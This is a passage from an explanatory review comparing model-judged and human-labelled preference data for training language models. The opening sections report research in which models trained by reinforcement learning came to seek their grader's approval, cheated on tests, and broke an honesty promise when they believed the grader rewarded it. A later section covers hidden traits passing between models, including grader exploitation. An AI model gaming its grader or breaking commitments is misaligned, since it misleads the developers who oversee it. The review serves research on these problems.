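where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

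They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as favoring opposite choices.

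| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, and it often stated this choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

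The grader in these documents was an automatic scorer of code, not the model itself, and the o3 results come from one training run. The results are still relevant to self-judgement, because a model that seeks its grader's approval will look for answers the grader overrates. Training on reward hacking strengthened this tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

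## How self-judged data differs from human-labelled data

Repeated self-training goes wrong mainly because the judge keeps making the same mistakes and the model learns to exploit them. People also make mistakes, but different people make partly different ones, so a developer can cancel some out by asking several people. But human labels cost far more and have their own biases.

### Independent and shared errors

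Suppose five people label a preference pair, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

A model that misjudges the same 20% of pairs every time stays at 80% accuracy however often the developer asks it, and asking repeatedly can even reduce its agreement with human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) averaged 16 sampled verdicts from Google's PaLM 2, and agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

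Using several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second model may therefore become less useful as a check on the first as models improve.

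Shared errors also distort what a judge rewards. Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. When it got a question wrong, it also marked correct answers as wrong, which led it to underrate stronger models.

A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

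$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a φ of 0.391 for nine models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. If φ stayed the same, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item.

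In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

Human labellers are not fully independent either. If most people in a group wrongly believe that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania, a majority vote will give the wrong answer. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) found that people labelling aerial images did better when they worked separately and voted than when they reviewed each other's work in turn. But voting did not reduce the number of missed objects, probably because everyone overlooked the same ones, such as objects in shadow or with low contrast.

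### How often people and models agree

Two people comparing the same pair of responses often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 73% to 77% for a set of Reddit summary comparisons. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of these summary pairs, a middle-sized one on 73.8%, and the smallest on 62.7%. On chatbot replies, the largest model agreed with the human label 69.1% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

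The 78% figure is higher than the rate of human agreement, but Lee and colleagues calculated it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and those pairs are presumably easier. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another without judging any better than they do. If 80% of people prefer the same response in each pair, two random people agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular response agrees with a random person 80% of the time. Such a judge reproduces the majority's preferences, including any mistakes.

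### Reinforcement learning from AI and human feedback

A more useful test is to train one model on each kind of label and compare the results. Lee and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF). They had the largest PaLM 2 model relabel the pairs in existing datasets of human comparisons. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train the smallest PaLM 2. The baseline was the same small model before reinforcement learning.

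Three people judged the results for each example. The table also gives the researchers' estimates of what the scores would have been if answer lengths had been equal.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
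| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |

Human raters compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels. They preferred the first model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so the two kinds of label worked about equally well on these tasks. AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness. This evidence is stronger than most in the field because no model judged the final answers.

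The judge was much larger than the model being trained, so part of the improvement could be distillation. When a judge of the same size as the student labelled the summaries, raters still preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time. Another experiment used strict self-evaluation, with a frozen copy of the starting model scoring replies for helpfulness during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the result 66% of the time, and the method worked about as well as human labels did on the same task.

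The equal results are surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the judge. Raters preferred the model trained with the more detailed prompt 59% of the time, although its reward model predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). A developer therefore can't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone which labels will produce the better model.

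These 2023 experiments covered short summaries and ordinary conversation. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accepts that AI feedback can match human feedback on such tasks, but still treats how the judge's bias affects training as a key question.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Since most pairs are easy, a developer can have a model label everything and pay people to check only the doubtful cases. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find those cases with a reward model trained on the AI labels. For each pair, they subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

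$$\Delta = r(x, y_{chosen}) - r(x, y_{rejected})$$

A large positive Δ means the label fits the general pattern of the data, so the method keeps it. A strongly negative Δ suggests a mistake, so the method reverses the label without human review. People label the pairs whose scores are low but less extreme, where the reward model finds no clear pattern. The researchers then train a new reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

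With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's public conversation dataset rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled. The gains depended on the human labels, since in a smaller test without any, five rounds of retraining raised accuracy on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training.

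| Labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Human labels after automatic correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

In the paper's main result, the mixed data beat a fully human-labelled set. However, the experiment took its "human" answers from public datasets instead of collecting new ones. The researchers first trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% of those for summaries. People would probably be less consistent than these corrected labels, especially on the hard pairs that the method sends them, so the 6% figure may be optimistic.

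The original human labels are a fairer comparison for GPT-4o's labels. The human labels did only slightly better, by 1.8 points on conversations and 0.2 on summaries. This fits the earlier finding that the two kinds of label are about equally useful. Neither kind improved the model much on conversations.

### When human labelling adds more

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage for human checking in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, but only under certain conditions. They built a collection of 40 million preference pairs to train reward models, and tested several ways of checking labels in the first round. Filtering new pairs with a group of language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved on the models' unaided result by 0.9 points.

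A further test varied what the human labellers had to work with.

| What the labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The labellers worked on different data in each condition, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. Unaided people may therefore have added nothing, much like the language models. The large gain came when labellers had to look up facts and have code run. This suggests that outside checks matter more than whether a person or a model makes the final decision, although the experiment did not test a model with the same tools and procedure.

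After eight rounds, the process ran without people. Reward models and language models used the existing human labels to guide their selection of pairs from the rest of the collection, leaving 26 million pairs for training. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model led all open reward models on seven benchmarks in July 2025.

### What a small human sample can correct

Simple statistics show why a few human labels can be worth more than many AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers n human labels and a larger set of N AI labels, and defines the AI labels as biased if the judge's probability of preferring a response differs from people's.

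Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer concise answers, and the true figure is 60%. An estimate from n human labels has an expected squared error of 0.24/n. If a model judge favours concise answers five percentage points too often, the expected squared error of its estimate can't fall below 0.05², or 0.0025, however many labels it produces. About 100 human labels give the same error.

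The developer can also combine the two, by using the human sample to measure the judge's bias and subtracting it:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{Z}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Z_i - \hat{Z}_i\right)$$

Z is a human label and Ẑ is the judge's label, each equal to 1 if the labeller prefers the concise answer and 0 otherwise. When N is very large, the remaining squared error is about (d − b²)/n, where d is how often the judge and the person disagree and b is the bias. With 10% disagreement, the developer needs only about 40% as many human labels as before. With 25% disagreement, which is typical given the agreement rates above, this simple correction saves no human labels. More elaborate methods can do better, but they also depend on how closely the judge's labels match human ones.

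### Cost, speed and coverage

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries for $0.06, including a second reading with the order reversed. Google's human labelling service would have charged about $0.67 per pair. Labelling all 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would therefore cost roughly $5,500 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people. Having GPT-4 label everything and people relabel 7% would cost about $9,800. The estimates exclude the cost of training labellers and hiring experts, so careful human labels would cost more.

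By AlpacaEval's figures, GPT-4 is also about 25 times as fast as people at comparing responses. At 100 comparisons an hour, people would need 260,000 hours to label the 26 million pairs in the Skywork data.

Models can also cover more subjects and languages than most teams of contractors, but they can't access some data. Xu and colleagues point out that a company may not let an outside service read its documents, so only its own experts can see the whole dataset and judge the difficult cases. A judge prompt written by someone who has not seen those cases may not cover them.

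### LIMA's hand-picked examples

Comparisons with machine-made data often use LIMA's 1,000 hand-curated examples as the human-made data. The 7B LIMA model scored 41.29% on the original AlpacaEval, while the model trained on 926 selected rewrites scored 74.29%. Li and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1,000 automatically generated examples can also do much to align a model.

The main difference is that ChatGPT wrote the responses. Length doesn't explain the 33-point gap, since the LIMA model also wrote long answers, and neither does selection, since even 926 random rewrites scored 72.1%.

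Preference leakage may have widened the gap, because the judge, GPT-4, came from the same company as ChatGPT. LIMA also came out before Llama 2, so its 7B model probably started from the weaker first LLaMA. The comparison shows that training on ChatGPT's writing can very cheaply produce a model that GPT-4 rates highly. Testing whether the rewritten examples are better than human ones would require human raters and the same base model for both datasets.

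### Faults in human labels

People share several of the biases found in model judges. They tend to rate longer answers higher, which is why adjusting for length in the RLAIF experiments lowered the human-rated win rates for summaries by 12 points. They also tend to favour answers that agree with them. A labeller who doesn't know the capital of Tanzania and has no time to look it up can only go by how convincing each response sounds. Training on such labels rewards persuasive errors, as does training on a weak judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the model trained on AI labels did not, but the difference was not statistically significant in a check of 70 examples.

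Public datasets seem to contain many mistaken labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes earlier research in which a reward model scored the rejected response higher in a significant share of human-labelled pairs. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, reversing such labels raised the trained model's win rate on conversations from 51.0% to 55.7%, so most of the reversed labels were probably wrong.

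A label that conflicts with a reward model's prediction isn't always a mistake. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that labellers may disagree about which response is best. If one labeller prefers a blunt answer and most others prefer a gentle one, the reward model learns the majority's preference, and the blunt choice looks like an error. Changing that label to match the prediction makes the data more consistent by removing a real difference in values.

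### Traits that the text does not show

Data written by a model can also carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student model on the numbers. The training data contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and produced lines such as "Purrfect!" The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

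Cloud and colleagues' theory depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In a simplified version, training gives the teacher a new trait by changing its weights by Δ_T. This also changes its outputs on unrelated prompts by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

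$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{T} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst not at all, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models start from different weights, they have different J matrices and the argument no longer works.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models to test how much it matters that teacher and student share a starting point. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

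| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The preference passed between unrelated models, but much less often and more weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer between larger Qwen and OLMo models. Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all of a model's weights instead.

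In the Pythia models, much of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Students trained on random numbers with the same frequencies acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Removing suspicious content is not a reliable safeguard against hidden traits. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that these traits can survive faithful paraphrasing. A judge may not even need to write anything to pass on a trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher prompted to have a trait, so the teacher influences the data only through which examples are selected.

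In self-evaluation, the judge is often a copy of the model in training, which is the closest possible match between teacher and student. An identical copy has no new traits to pass on. But if an earlier round of training has taught the judge to exploit its grader, for example, the text it writes or selects might pass that habit to its successor even if every example looks harmless. The animal experiments don't show how likely this is. Human labels can carry hidden patterns too, but a person doesn't share starting weights with the student, so the mechanism in the formula doesn't apply.

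### Whose values a label expresses

A human label records the judgement of a contractor who follows a developer's instructions and may have little in common with the model's users. It also reflects what the contractor wants from an assistant, which may differ from what the contractor would say. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human preferences can make a model's responses less like human ones, even when people wrote all the responses used in training.

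An AI label reflects the preferences that the judge learned in training and those written into its prompt. Many of these preferences came from people; the judge in the self-rewarding experiments, for example, learned from human rankings. But when it labels new data, nobody can tell whose opinion a particular label reflects. Written principles, like those in Constitutional AI, at least let outsiders read the standard that the judge is supposed to apply.

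Training can also turn a narrow majority in the labels into a near-unanimous preference in the model, whoever provides the labels. If 60% of labels favour response A over response B, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the KL-penalised objective behind DPO, with β = 0.1, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B rise by a factor of exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that gave the two responses equally often before training would then give A 98% of the time, even though 40% of labels favoured B.

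When someone disputes a human label, the developer can ask the labeller what they meant, if the project recorded who they were. The labeller may admit a mistake or explain a reading of the instructions that nobody had considered. A developer can also ask a model for its reasons, but the explanation is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. The developer can learn more by running the model again with the responses in a different order or a principle reworded, which is harder to do with a person who remembers the first attempt.

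Responsibility for a label is easier to assign when a person makes the decision. When a model does, only the developer who chose the model and wrote its prompt can be held responsible. The Skywork procedure lets human labellers consult language models but makes the labellers responsible for the final judgement. Lee and colleagues, whose results favour AI labels, still recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.
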